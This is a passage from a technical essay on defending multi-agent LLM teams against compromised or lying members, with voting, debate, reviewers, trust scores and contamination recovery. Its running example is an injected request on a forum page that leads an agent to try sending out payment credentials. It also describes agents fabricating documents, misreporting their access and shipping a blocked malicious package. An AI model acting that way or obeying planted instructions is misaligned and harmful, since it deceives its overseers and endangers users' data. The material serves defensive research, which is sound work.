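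Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In later work, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to prevent shared failures.

Coding agents show the same pattern. Shape of Code describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had agents from five vendors write 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages.

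| Programs | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The three totals for agents are almost identical, which suggests that the same few mistakes recurred regardless of language. Using several vendors didn't make the failures independent either, though the experiment doesn't show how much worse a single vendor's model would have done.

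Giving the shop's programmer, tester and reviewer different instructions therefore won't make them three independent voters. If all three rely on the reader's page, the vote counts the same evidence three times. They would be more independent if they ran different models and worked from different evidence, such as the supplier's page, the payment logs and a live test.

### Voting before or after debate

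Debate adds a second source of shared errors. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three copies of the same model, none instructed to mislead. In a control called reflection, each copy reconsidered only its own answer, for as many rounds as in the debate.

After twelve rounds, the three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, and the reflecting agents counted as 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for reflection. These figures cover only questions on which the first answers differed. About 94% to 99% of debates on those questions ended unanimously, compared to roughly 36% with reflection.

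Debate made the answers less independent but improved accuracy only slightly. In shorter debates of three rounds, the majority answer for two models was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The third model gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
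| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Unanimous errors are especially awkward for an orchestrator, because disagreement is often its only sign that an answer needs checking.

Many of the agents seem to have changed their minds before working through the problem again. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Among agents that later changed their answer in a debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13% to 35% for reflecting agents. The agents' written reasoning therefore often came after the decision, so an orchestrator shouldn't treat three similar explanations as three separate checks.

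All three models were small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters, so larger models may keep their independence better. GPT-4o, for example, rarely gave up a correct answer in the debates with an adversary.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result by Choi and colleagues (2025), who modelled agents that update their beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers. If an agent's belief equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs, a round of debate leaves its expected belief in the correct answer unchanged.

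A simpler model shows the advantage of voting before agents copy one another. Suppose two of three agents start with the right answer, and at each step one agent, chosen at random, copies another. They eventually all agree, with a two in three chance of being right, whereas a majority vote on their first answers would always be right. If the wrong agent is a liar that never changes its answer, the three can only ever agree on the liar's answer.

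Real agents do a little better than random copying. When the groups Batra and colleagues studied started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 67% in the random copying model.

Choi and colleagues' result holds only when the agents have no better evidence than each other's answers. Hu and colleagues (also summarised by Yoa and colleagues) proved that debate can beat a vote if at least one first answer fits the truth clearly better than any alternative and the other agents respond to that. A mathematical proof that anyone can check may be such an answer, unlike an unsupported claim about the supplier's delay.

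### Filtering answers by their content

Self-Anchored Consensus, the protocol of Lee and colleagues, replaces stated confidence with each member's own scores for its neighbours' answers. If at most *F* = 1 of the programmer's neighbours is unreliable, a round would go like this:

1. The programmer writes its own answer and scores it for correctness, say 0.7.
2. It receives the others' answers and scores them itself, ignoring any confidence the senders state. The reader gets 0.3, the tester 0.6, the log analyst 0.8 and the reviewer 0.9.
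3. It picks out the answers that scored below its own, which are the reader's and the tester's, and discards the *F* lowest of them. Only the reader's answer goes.
4. It revises its own answer using the three that remain and their scores, or keeps it if none of them is better.
5. It scores the new answer, and the next round begins.

The graph needs enough links for this to work. If a member has only *F* neighbours, it may discard everything it receives. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least *F* + 1 links to members outside that group. A fully linked team of five meets this condition for *F* = 1, but a star or a ring of five does not.

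Most of the experiments used seven members: four with a strong model, two with a weak one, and the fully confident adversary. The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest members in fully linked teams, before and after six rounds.

| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
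| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025, three adversaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The method withstands false confidence much better than CP-WBFT. But the strong members' final answers scored slightly lower than their first answers in all four rows. The weak members usually improved, for example from 26% to 34% in the first row. In a separate test with small open models, the strong members improved too.

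The published comparisons don't include a plain vote on the first answers, but its result can be worked out for the last row. Four honest members out of seven were right on every problem, so a majority vote would have been too. Six rounds of filtering and revision lowered the honest majority's accuracy to 93% and took 91 model calls, compared with seven for the vote.

Filtering is more promising when the honest members are too weak or too few to win a vote, provided they can recognize a good answer. The mathematical guarantee is only that every answer a member keeps scores at least as high as the reliable answer that member rates lowest, so a liar's wrong answer will pass if it looks convincing. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident member may reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. Their adversary only replayed a weak model's answers, so the experiments provide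 little evidence about a liar that tailors its arguments to the members reading them.

### Counting answers from every round

The Free-MAD method of Cui and colleagues scores answers from every round of a debate, whereas an ordinary vote counts only the last round. Each member's first answer earns 20 points. In each round of debate that follows, an answer earns 20 points from a member that keeps it and 30 from a member that switches to it, and loses 25 for each member that abandons it. The orchestrator divides the points from the first of these rounds by two, from the second by three, and so on, because later answers are more likely to reflect conformity. The answer with the most points wins.

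Suppose the shop's four honest members all start with the right answer and the fifth member is a liar. The table shows what happens after one round of debate if the liar persuades some of them.

| Honest members persuaded | Vote on last answers | Free-MAD points, right to wrong | Free-MAD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 2, right | 97.5 to 45 | Right |
| 2 | 2 to 3, wrong | 75 to 60 | Right |
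| 3 | 1 to 4, wrong | 52.5 to 75 | Wrong |

Free-MAD tolerates one more conversion than a vote on the last answers. A vote on the first drafts would have been right in all three cases. Free-MAD does better than a vote on the first drafts when debate corrects a mistake. If two members start right and three start wrong, and one of the three switches to the right answer, Free-MAD chooses the right answer by 75 points to 67.5.

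The bonus for switching is the weak point. Cui and colleagues treat a change of mind as a sign that a member has found a better answer. That is reasonable if the members are honest and are told to switch only when they find a clear error in their own work, as in one version of Free-MAD. But a persuasive liar gets the same bonus for every member it misleads.

In tests on eight sets of questions with one round of debate, the points system did most of the work.

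| Instruction to members | Majority of last answers | Points from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Resist the majority | 55.7% | 64.4% |

These teams had only three or four members and mixed a strong model with a much weaker one, which makes ties and bad majorities common. The table also leaves out a vote on first answers. Cui and colleagues tested an attack that stopped some members from receiving messages, but no member lied. Accuracy fell by up to 20% with majority voting and hardly at all with Free-MAD.

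### Where a vote does not work

Votes can be counted only if two members can give the same answer. Two programmers asked to stop the double charges will almost never write the same code, so each version would get one vote. The shop can't add up votes on a long report or a design either. Even exact calculations can seem to disagree. In an earlier experiment with the missile program, versions that had computed the same result differed slightly in the last digits, so Knight and Leveson gave all their students one function for comparing numbers. For open-ended work, the shop can run each proposed repair on the same test payments and compare the results, or ask the members to vote on a narrower question, such as whether a particular repair charges each order once.

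The team has to vote on an action before anyone can carry it out, and the orchestrator has to choose how many approvals to require. With one liar in a team of five, it has to require at least two approvals so that the liar can't trigger an action alone, and at most four so that the liar can't block every action.

Within that range, requiring more approvals blocks more bad changes but also more good ones. Suppose each honest member judges a change correctly 80% of the time, while the liar approves every bad change and rejects every good one. If the orchestrator requires three approvals, it releases 82% of good changes and 18% of bad ones. Requiring four lowers those figures to 41% and 3%.

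Some safety-critical systems avoid the choice by stopping at any disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separate programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. This works if stopping is safe. The shop could hold an unapproved change overnight, but customers would still be charged twice in the meantime.

A vote is also unsuitable when only one member has the relevant fact. If the other four know only the old delay of thirty seconds, the reader's honest report of ten seconds loses by four votes to one. Filtering by content could also reject the reader's answer, because the programmer would score that answer against what it already believes.

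## Reviewers, inspectors and trust scores

A vote can't choose between two different repairs, and the majority can outvote the only member who knows about the supplier's new delay. The shop can instead check each member's work directly. A reviewer reads the work and judges whether it looks right, while an evidence checker runs the code or opens the source. Over many tasks, a trust score gives less weight to members whose past work was poor.

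| Check | What it examines | What it returns | What it can do if it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The work, and often its author's explanation | An approval, an objection or a corrected version | Approve bad work, block good work, or add errors while "correcting" |
| Evidence checker | The work, plus a test run, a log or a source | A test result or a quotation | Report a test it never ran or invent a quotation |
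| Trust score | Grades for past work | A weight for each member | Raise a liar's weight and lower an honest member's |

A bad supervisor can do more damage than a bad worker. Huang and colleagues tested this in Camel, a two-agent programming team in which a worker writes code and a supervisor gives instructions and asks for corrections. The team solved 29.3% of problems when the worker was faulty and 25.3% when the supervisor was.

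### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues also tested two review methods. Challenger adds a passage to every member's standing instructions that lets the agent question other members' work. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before delivery.

The table gives the share of 164 programming problems solved by a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

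| Coder | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Told to make subtle errors | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Sound, but software put errors into its messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The abstract's claim that the defences recover up to 96.4% of errors comes from the middle row, the better of two results for this team. The faulty coder lowered the team's accuracy by 32.9 percentage points, and the two defences together restored 31.7. The 96.4% is therefore a share of lost accuracy, equal to about 52 of 54 problems. The defences had almost no effect on accuracy when the coder was not faulty.

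*PropGuard* (2026) included the same two defences in its comparison and reported much worse results. The table shows the share of agents the attack compromised in teams arranged as a chain.

| Attack | No defence | Challenger | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 52.0% | 44.4% | 50.7% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Wrong answers, mathematics | 24.7% | 41.0% | 39.7% |
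| Hostile tool output | 44.0% | 45.0% | 18.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3% | 32.7% | 31.3% |

In mathematics, both defences made the attack more successful. The share of tasks on which the team withstood the attack fell from 75.0% to 58.3% with Challenger and 61.7% with Inspector. These percentages fit 45, 35 and 37 tasks out of 60, so each figure is rough. But the defences also raised attack success in tree, star and random graphs, from 23–27% to 37–42%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

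The choice of model probably explains little of the difference between the two papers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in their main experiments, and the agents in *PropGuard* ran GPT-4o-mini, which is similar in age and capability.

The attacks differed more. In the programming team, one of the three members hid mistakes in code, and the team also had a compiler, which catches some errors without a reviewer. In a mathematics attack, several members argue for the same wrong answer. One example from *PropGuard*, a general-knowledge question, has three attackers among eight agents. A reviewer can fix a bug it finds but may adopt a wrong proof if it is persuasive. Telling honest members to question their colleagues may also lead them to question right answers. This explanation is a guess, because *PropGuard* reports these defences only under attack and so can't show how often they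 spoil good work when there is no attack.

In both papers, the reviewer reads text that the untrusted member wrote and could have designed to influence the reviewer. Huang and colleagues found that a comment saying a bug had been fixed could get faulty code accepted in all six of their team designs. In their example, the team noticed the error without the comment. The shop can prevent this particular trick by removing comments before review. Inspector may have done well against hostile tool output because an instruction in the middle of data is easier to spot than a flaw in an argument.

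Inspector rewrites messages, so when it mistakes a good message for a bad one, the recipient gets a worse version and never sees the original. A safer reviewer would leave the original in place and attach an objection.

### Running the code and opening the source

Checking reports against evidence from outside the team can expose errors that can't be found by reading the reports alone. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a model combined reports from workers, one of whom had been corrupted by an attacker. The model reached the wrong result in 96.3% of 780 trials, compared with none when that worker was honest. Adding a verifier that supplied the original source brought the error rate back to zero.

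A simulated version of the test compared a verifier that quoted the source with one that only stated the right answer. With the quotation, none of the three models tested made an error in 180 trials. Without it, the results were measurably different for only one model. The models therefore often accepted an honest verifier's answer without evidence, which is a weakness because they may also accept a liar's. The orchestrator can check a quotation by looking up the passage.

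The way a report arrives can also affect whether a model accepts it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never adopted a fabricated claim that came as a message from a peer, but did adopt the same claim when it came as the result of a task they had delegated. The orchestrator may therefore trust a checker too much if it calls the checker like a tool.

A file that an agent supplies may be fabricated. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not obtain a document they needed. Some wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and used it as if they had downloaded it. These fabrications included medical records and policy reports. The reviewer should therefore not rely on a copy of the supplier's page saved by the shop's reader. An ordinary program can download the page again, record its address and the time, and store it where no member can change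 it.

The real page may also be wrong. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, warns that attackers can mislead a fact-checking system by contaminating the outside sources it uses. A second agent that opened the page on the supplier's forum would see the same planted request as the reader. If an outsider had changed ten seconds to a hundred on that page, the second agent would also confirm the false number. Measuring the delay on the supplier's test system avoids both problems.

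### Agreement that nobody checked

Agents rarely make such checks on their own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files, tools and instructions and worked for a different person or organization. The study found no case in which an agent reopened a source or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents redid calculations.

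In one run, the agents had to find out who had won the 2026 football World Cup, but none of them had web access. One agent reported that its attempts to reach the web had failed. A second replied that this matched its own findings and wrote, "two independent agents, two independent checks, same conclusion". They correctly concluded that the whole group was offline, although each had tested only its own connection and neither had examined the other's evidence.

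The same reasoning can fail when an agent does have access. In another run, only one agent could reach the web. After its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, the agent told the others it had no access, without trying another route. The team never found the answer. A different agent with the same access used a command-line program instead and found the result.

Second-hand evidence can also look like corroboration. In a third run, a coordinator reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading quotations its colleagues had sent. The quotations were real, but the coordinator had not opened any of the four sources, so it would have written the same sentence if a colleague had made the quotations up.

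Even a good check can fail if the checker lacks authority. In a simulated security incident, an analyst correctly objected that the lead had isolated the wrong machine. The lead refused to change the decision, and the analyst then entered the wrong machine in its own official record, although its written account named the right one. In a software release, one agent marked a malicious package as blocked and another shipped it anyway.

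Shekkizhar and colleagues found verification only where the system forced it, for example through a program that compared two results and stopped if they differed. They used automatic tagging to find failures and reviewed the important cases by hand, so they may have missed some verification. Their agents also served separate organizations, and members of a single team may find it easier to inspect each other's sources.

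An independent checker needs a separate context, meaning it records its verdict before seeing the author's reasoning or anyone else's verdict. It also needs separate evidence, which it gets by opening the source or running the test itself. Preferably, it should also run a different model, because copies of one model tend to share mistakes. Separate evidence is probably the most valuable of the three, since two different models that read the same false page are likely to agree.

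In the shop, the tester could receive the original complaint and the changed code, but not the programmer's explanation or the reviewer's opinion. It would then replay the payments that had charged customers twice. The orchestrator's software, rather than the programmer, would hold back the release until the test passed.

### Drawing reviewers at random

If one fixed reviewer approves every change, an attacker needs to compromise only that reviewer. *SolidWall*, an anonymous draft, proposes drawing a small committee at random for each piece of work, so that nobody knows in advance who will review it. A proposal goes ahead only if enough committee members approve it.

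If three of ten agents are bad, a single randomly chosen reviewer is bad 30% of the time, while a randomly chosen committee of five has a bad majority 8.3% of the time.

A committee's advantage over a single reviewer shrinks when honest reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an honest programmer in the shop's team writes a flawed repair, and one of the other four members is bad and would approve it. If each honest reviewer independently approves a flawed repair 20% of the time, one random reviewer lets it through 40% of the time. A random committee of three that needs two approvals lets it through about 30% of the time, but the committee takes three reviews instead of one.

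### How a trust score works

A team that handles many tasks can learn whose work to rely on. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each member a score between 0 and 1, usually starting at 0.5. After each task, a judge grades the team's answer from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) and estimates how much each member contributed to it. The update rule is

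new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × grade)

where *η*, the learning rate, sets how fast scores change. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and a member with a score of 0.5 made 40% of the contribution. If the answer was good, the member's score rises to 0.5 × 1.04 = 0.52. If it was bad, the score falls to 0.48. The orchestrator then gives more weight to the answers of members with higher scores.

The paper's worked examples don't follow this rule. In one of them, the score of a member that contributed nothing to a wrong answer rose from 0.4841 to 0.4940, but the printed rule would leave it unchanged. The numbers fit a rule that measures each member's contribution against an equal share, which is 0.2 in a team of five. Under that rule, a member that contributes nothing to a good answer loses credit, so the shop's log analyst would lose credit on every successful task that doesn't need the logs.

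Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on teams of five small open models, three of them adversarial. With Qwen2.5 agents, the method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems to 75.5%, from 65% with a coordinator that didn't see the scores. A simple majority vote did better on those problems, although most of the voters were adversarial. Some adversaries had switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they were weak opponents.

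The method depends heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy fell by 54%. The new judge misjudged contributions and sometimes returned only two scores for five agents.

GPT-4o mini also failed as a judge of code, often giving full marks to programs that didn't work even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On a sample of 50 problems, teams that used its scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion. Running the tests would have graded the programs much more accurately than asking a model to read them. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that if a stronger judge is available, it may be simpler to give that judge the task.

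Members' opinions of each other are a weak basis for a trust score. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that how much models say they trust one another is a poor guide to how they behave, for example in investment games. Agents may also make poor use of good trust estimates, and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) measures the resulting loss in repeated negotiations. The orchestrator's software should therefore apply the weights itself instead of telling members whom to trust.

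### The member that waits

A trust score is weakest against a member that does honest work until a task matters. Suppose such a member contributes equally to 20 good answers. Under the printed rule with *η* = 0.1, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.74, as would an honest colleague's. If the member then lies about a large payment and is responsible for 60% of the bad result, its score falls only to 0.70. It would take seven such lies to bring the score below 0.5.

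*DynaTrust* (2026) lets trust rise slowly and fall quickly. It counts good and bad evidence about each member, and the trust score is the good count divided by the total. For example, if both counts start at 1, a member with 20 good actions has a score of 21/22, or 0.95. A bad action that counts once would lower this to 21/23, or 0.91. If it counts as 20, the score falls to 21/42, or 0.5.

Heavy penalties are dangerous if they also apply to honest mistakes. A member that is right 90% of the time would score only about 0.31 if each error counted 20 times. *DynaTrust* reserves the sharp drop for confirmed unsafe behaviour, so it still needs a reliable way to tell an attack from an error. Even an immediate drop comes after the lie, and by then the payment may already have gone out. A good record can justify fewer checks on a member's drafts, but payments should still require approval.

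### False alarms

A reviewer that flags suspicious members will also flag innocent ones. Suppose 20 of 100 members are bad, and a reviewer flags 80% of the bad members and 10% of the good ones. It flags 16 bad members and 8 good ones, so a third of the members it flags are innocent.

The share depends strongly on how common bad members are. If one member in 20 is bad, the same reviewer flags an average of 4 bad members and 9.5 good ones for every 100 members it reviews, so about 70% of those it flags are good.

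False flags also accumulate over repeated reviews. In the shop's team of five with one bad member, a single round of reviews has a 34% chance of flagging at least one of the four good members. If errors are independent from task to task, a good member has a 65% chance of being flagged at least once within ten tasks. A team that permanently excluded members after one flag would soon lose most of its good members.

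A second, independent review helps protect good members. If the team acts only when both reviewers flag a member, then out of 100 members, 20 of them bad, it acts against 12.8 bad members and 0.8 good ones on average. Good members fall from 33% to 6% of those it acts against, but the team catches only 64% of bad members instead of 80%. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict, the share of good members among those it acts against stays at 33%.

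The response to one flag should therefore take little work and be easy to reverse. If the reviewer flags the shop's reader, the orchestrator can hold back any action that relies on the reader's report and have the tester measure the delay. If the tester also measures ten seconds, the programmer can use the number and the reader can keep working.

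## Removing contamination and resuming work

Suppose the shop's safeguards stopped an attack, but only after it had spread. The reader copied the planted request into its summary, the programmer made it part of its plan, and the program that checks actions blocked the programmer's attempt to send the payment credentials to an outside address. The request is still in the summary, in the plan and perhaps in the shared notes. If the orchestrator tells the programmer to try again, the programmer will read the same text and may repeat the attempt.

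Recovery takes six steps:

1. Detect the problem. Here the blocked action is the alarm. A failed test or a reviewer's objection could also raise one, though reviewers sometimes flag innocent members.
2. Stop the member. The orchestrator suspends the tools of the reader and the programmer and holds back their messages. It doesn't yet know who else has read the summary, so it also pauses every action with outside effects. It keeps copies of everything, because the next step needs them.
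3. Find everything that derives from the member's output, using taint marks and the record of who read what.
4. Discard or rebuild each of those items.
5. Rerun the affected steps in their original order.
6. Decide whether the member may return.

For the shop, the third and fourth steps could produce a list like this:

| Item | Derives from the forum page? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Log analyst's report | No | Keep |
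| Reader's summary | Yes | Set aside as evidence |
| Ten-second delay | Yes | Have the tester measure it |
| Programmer's plan | Yes | Write again |
| Code change | Yes | Write again |
| Test result | Yes, it describes the old code | Run again |
| Note in the project folder | Yes | Delete, and look for copies |

The team can keep the log analyst's report only because the log analyst never received the summary. In a fully linked team, every member would have read the summary within one round, and the only clean work left would be the drafts that the orchestrator saved before the discussion. Limiting communication therefore also reduces how much work a team has to redo.

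Searching for contaminated items is risky because one missed copy can start the problem again. If the orchestrator has a 95% chance of finding each of five contaminated items, independently, it will miss at least one 23% of the time. The orchestrator can instead start with an empty context and admit only what it can justify. A missed copy then does no harm unless someone admits it to the new context.

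### Starting again from a clean context

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, took this second approach. Their system, ESC-CR, protects an agent that writes code (the coder) using messages from other agents. The attacker can alter a message, leaving its useful information in place and adding an instruction that the user never authorized. If the shop used ESC-CR, with the programmer as the coder, it would work as follows:

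1. Before anyone considers the reader's message, ESC-CR draws up a list of permissions from the user's task, a store of trusted evidence and the shop's policy. The list states what the program must do, which effects it may have, which it may not, and exactly which files, addresses or accounts it may touch. The message plays no part in this step, so nothing in it can add a permission.
2. The programmer reads the message and writes a program.
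3. A checker outside the model works out what effects the program could have. It releases the program only if the program passes its tests and every effect is on the list. Any effect that the checker can't identify counts as forbidden.
4. If the checker rejects the program, ESC-CR marks as tainted the program, the message and anything on record as derived from them. If it can't tell which message was responsible, it marks every untrusted message the programmer had seen.
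5. ESC-CR breaks the message into separate claims, such as "the delay is ten seconds", and looks for each one in the trusted store. It keeps a claim only if the store confirms it, and it copies the value from the store instead of from the message. A partial or ambiguous match counts as no match.
6. The programmer starts again with the task, the permissions, the confirmed claims and a short category explaining the rejection. It sees neither the original message nor the rejected program.
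7. The same checker examines the new program. After a set number of failed attempts, ESC-CR releases nothing.

If the checker never overlooks an effect and the list grants nothing that the policy forbids, no released program can violate the policy. The first condition is harder to meet. In one test, the checker caught all 5,000 attack programs and raised no false alarms on 500 harmless ones, while an older version that searched for suspicious wording caught only 40. Xu and colleagues don't claim that the checker would recognize every effect a program could have.

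The evaluation compared ESC-CR with three simpler responses to an attack. The first retries with the altered message and the rejected program still in the context, the second drops the message, and the third retries from the trusted task alone. Every method could generate at most two programs per problem. The table shows how often each method released a working program with no unauthorized effects when the coder received a single message. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of 164 and 500 short programming problems.

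| Model and problems | Same context | Message dropped | Clean retry | ESC-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 0.61% | 84.15% | 85.37% | 82.93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MBPP | 0.00% | 65.20% | 66.40% | 63.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 0.00% | 71.34% | 71.95% | 70.12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MBPP | 0.00% | 55.40% | 55.60% | 52.80% |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 0.00% | 30.49% | 34.76% | 38.41% |
| Mistral-7B, MBPP | 0.40% | 29.20% | 25.20% | 34.40% |

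The 0.61% in the first row is one problem solved out of 164. The other three methods solved 138, 140 and 136, so removing the contaminated text mattered far more than the method of removal. ESC-CR scored slightly below the simpler methods with both Qwen models and above them with Mistral. ESC-CR let through one unauthorized program among Mistral's 500 MBPP problems and none in the other rows.

The first method probably failed partly because the models always chose the most likely next word, so a second attempt from nearly the same context tends to resemble the first. Random sampling might have recovered a few more programs. The contaminated context contained both the altered message and the rejected program, and the comparison doesn't show which did more harm. When the coder received messages from several agents instead of one, the same method did slightly better, reaching 8.54% for Qwen3.5-9B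 on HumanEval.

The coder can solve all of these problems without the message, so dropping it is an easy choice. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second set of tasks that left out a detail the coder needed, such as part of an interface specification. The message supplied that detail along with the unauthorized instruction. Each figure below comes from 200 attacked trials.

| Model | Senders | Message dropped | ESC-CR |
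|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | One | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Several | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | One | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Several | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | One | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Several | 28.5% | 30.5% |

The trusted store already held the missing detail in all these tasks. ESC-CR could look it up, but the method that dropped the message had no access to it, so the 44.5-point gap in the first row may come more from the store than from the recovery procedure. A closer comparison would drop the message and give the coder the right entry from the store. The message was useful only for identifying which entry mattered, though that could be valuable if the store is large.

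The shop would benefit less, because its trusted store may not contain the delay. If the ten seconds appear only on the forum page, ESC-CR will discard the true delay along with the planted request, and the programmer will restart without it. The tester can solve this by measuring the delay on the supplier's test system and adding the result to the store before the second attempt.

On AgentDojo, ESC-CR completed 73% of 2,240 attacked runs and no attack succeeded, while the undefended agent completed 8%. But the undefended agent also completed only 9 of 120 tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 88 for ESC-CR. A defence against attacks shouldn't improve results this much on tasks without attacks, so the undefended setup probably had some other fault, and the 65-point difference on attacked runs is a poor estimate of what ESC-CR adds.

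### Tracing the damage to its source

Starting from an empty context takes little effort when the team has to rewrite one short program, but after several rounds of discussion among many members it would discard a lot of sound work. The defence in *PropGuard* instead looks for where the contamination began, repairs it there and recomputes what followed.

The method first draws a map of the whole run. Each point on the map is one member in one round, such as "programmer, round 2". Arrows lead from each point to the same member in the next round, and to any colleague that used its message. A small program gives every point a quick, rough risk score based only on the members' replies.

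A second model, the inspector, then starts from the riskiest points and works outwards. At each step it receives the messages, memory and tool results around the points already chosen, and either adds a neighbouring point or stops. Training rewarded it for finding truly malicious points and penalised it for each point it added, so it learned to keep its selection small.

Finally, a diagnosing model judges whether each selected point is harmful and, if so, whether the harm came from a message, a tool, memory or the member itself. A harmful point is a source if no other harmful point leads to it. The system repairs only the sources, for example by removing an instruction, cleaning a memory entry or running a tool again. It then replays everything downstream in order, so that the other members recompute their answers from corrected inputs. In the shop, it would remove the planted request from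 the reader's summary but leave the delay in, and the programmer would write its plan again.

The table gives the results for teams arranged in a chain, after three rounds of discussion. The agents ran GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | Compromised agents, before and after repair | Tasks on which the team withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 52.0% → 16.0% | 46.7% → 75.0% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 40.7% → 12.3% | 60.0% → 90.0% |
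| Wrong answers, mathematics | 24.7% → 8.0% | 75.0% → 91.7% |
| Hostile tool output | 44.0% → 6.3% | 58.3% → 95.0% |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3% → 6.7% | 75.0% → 93.3% |

Repair also worked better than cutting out the harmful parts. Randomly linked teams withstood 77% to 87% of attacks with cutting, depending on the type of attack, and about 7 to 10 percentage points more with repair. Cutting removes good information along with bad, as dropping the message did in the ESC-CR tests.

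The method depends on finding the true source. If the diagnosing model identifies the programmer's plan as the source when the request came from the reader's summary, the replay will feed the summary to the programmer again. The diagnosing model also has to read the suspicious text, so a well-written attack might mislead it as well as the members. The researchers trained the inspector on simulated attacks in which they knew which points were malicious. It worked on chains, trees and stars after training only on random graphs, but the tests covered just three families of attack.

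*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles the original attackers and the members they mislead separately. A member counts as infected if it is not under the attacker's control and gave a good answer at first but a bad one later. Dealing with the attackers alone leaves infected members free to spread the error. In one experiment, leaving infected members untreated raised attack success after three rounds by 11% for poisoned memory and 30% for hostile tools.

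The distinction helps with detection too. An infected member must have received the error from a neighbour, so at least one of its neighbours should be an attacker or also infected. If a member seems infected but all its neighbours look sound, INFA-GUARD either clears the member or reclassifies a neighbour. This gives some protection to members that make honest mistakes.

INFA-GUARD then replaces an attacker with a copy of the member that seems least likely to be an attacker, including that member's role, memory and tools. It leaves an infected member in place and has a language model remove the harmful content from that member's reply. It doesn't change the links between members.

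In the shop, the programmer would count as infected and keep its role, which seems right. Replacing the reader with a copy of the log analyst would work less well, because the copy can study payment records but can't open web pages, which the team needs. Two identical log analysts would also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes any later vote less reliable. The method suits teams whose members all answer the same question, as they did in most of the tests.

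With GPT-4o-mini agents in random graphs, INFA-GUARD lowered attack success from 67.5% to 2.1% for hostile tool output and from 59.3% to 23.3% for wrong answers on common sense questions. *PropGuard* used the same model, kind of graph and set of tool attacks but reports a smaller drop for INFA-GUARD, from 48.3% to 17.7%, while PropGuard's own method reached 7.3%. Each method looks best in its developers' own test, so ranking them would require an outside comparison.

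### What a rollback leaves behind

Many agent systems offer an easier way to recover. They periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of part of the system's state, and a rollback restores an earlier checkpoint. The shop could roll back to the last checkpoint saved before the reader opened the forum page. But Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe to Resume?* that a rollback can work as designed and still leave the system in a state that could never have arisen in normal work.

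The study ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run. It looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example in the shop | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the state | The conversation goes back in time, but the contaminated note stays in the project folder | 67.2% |
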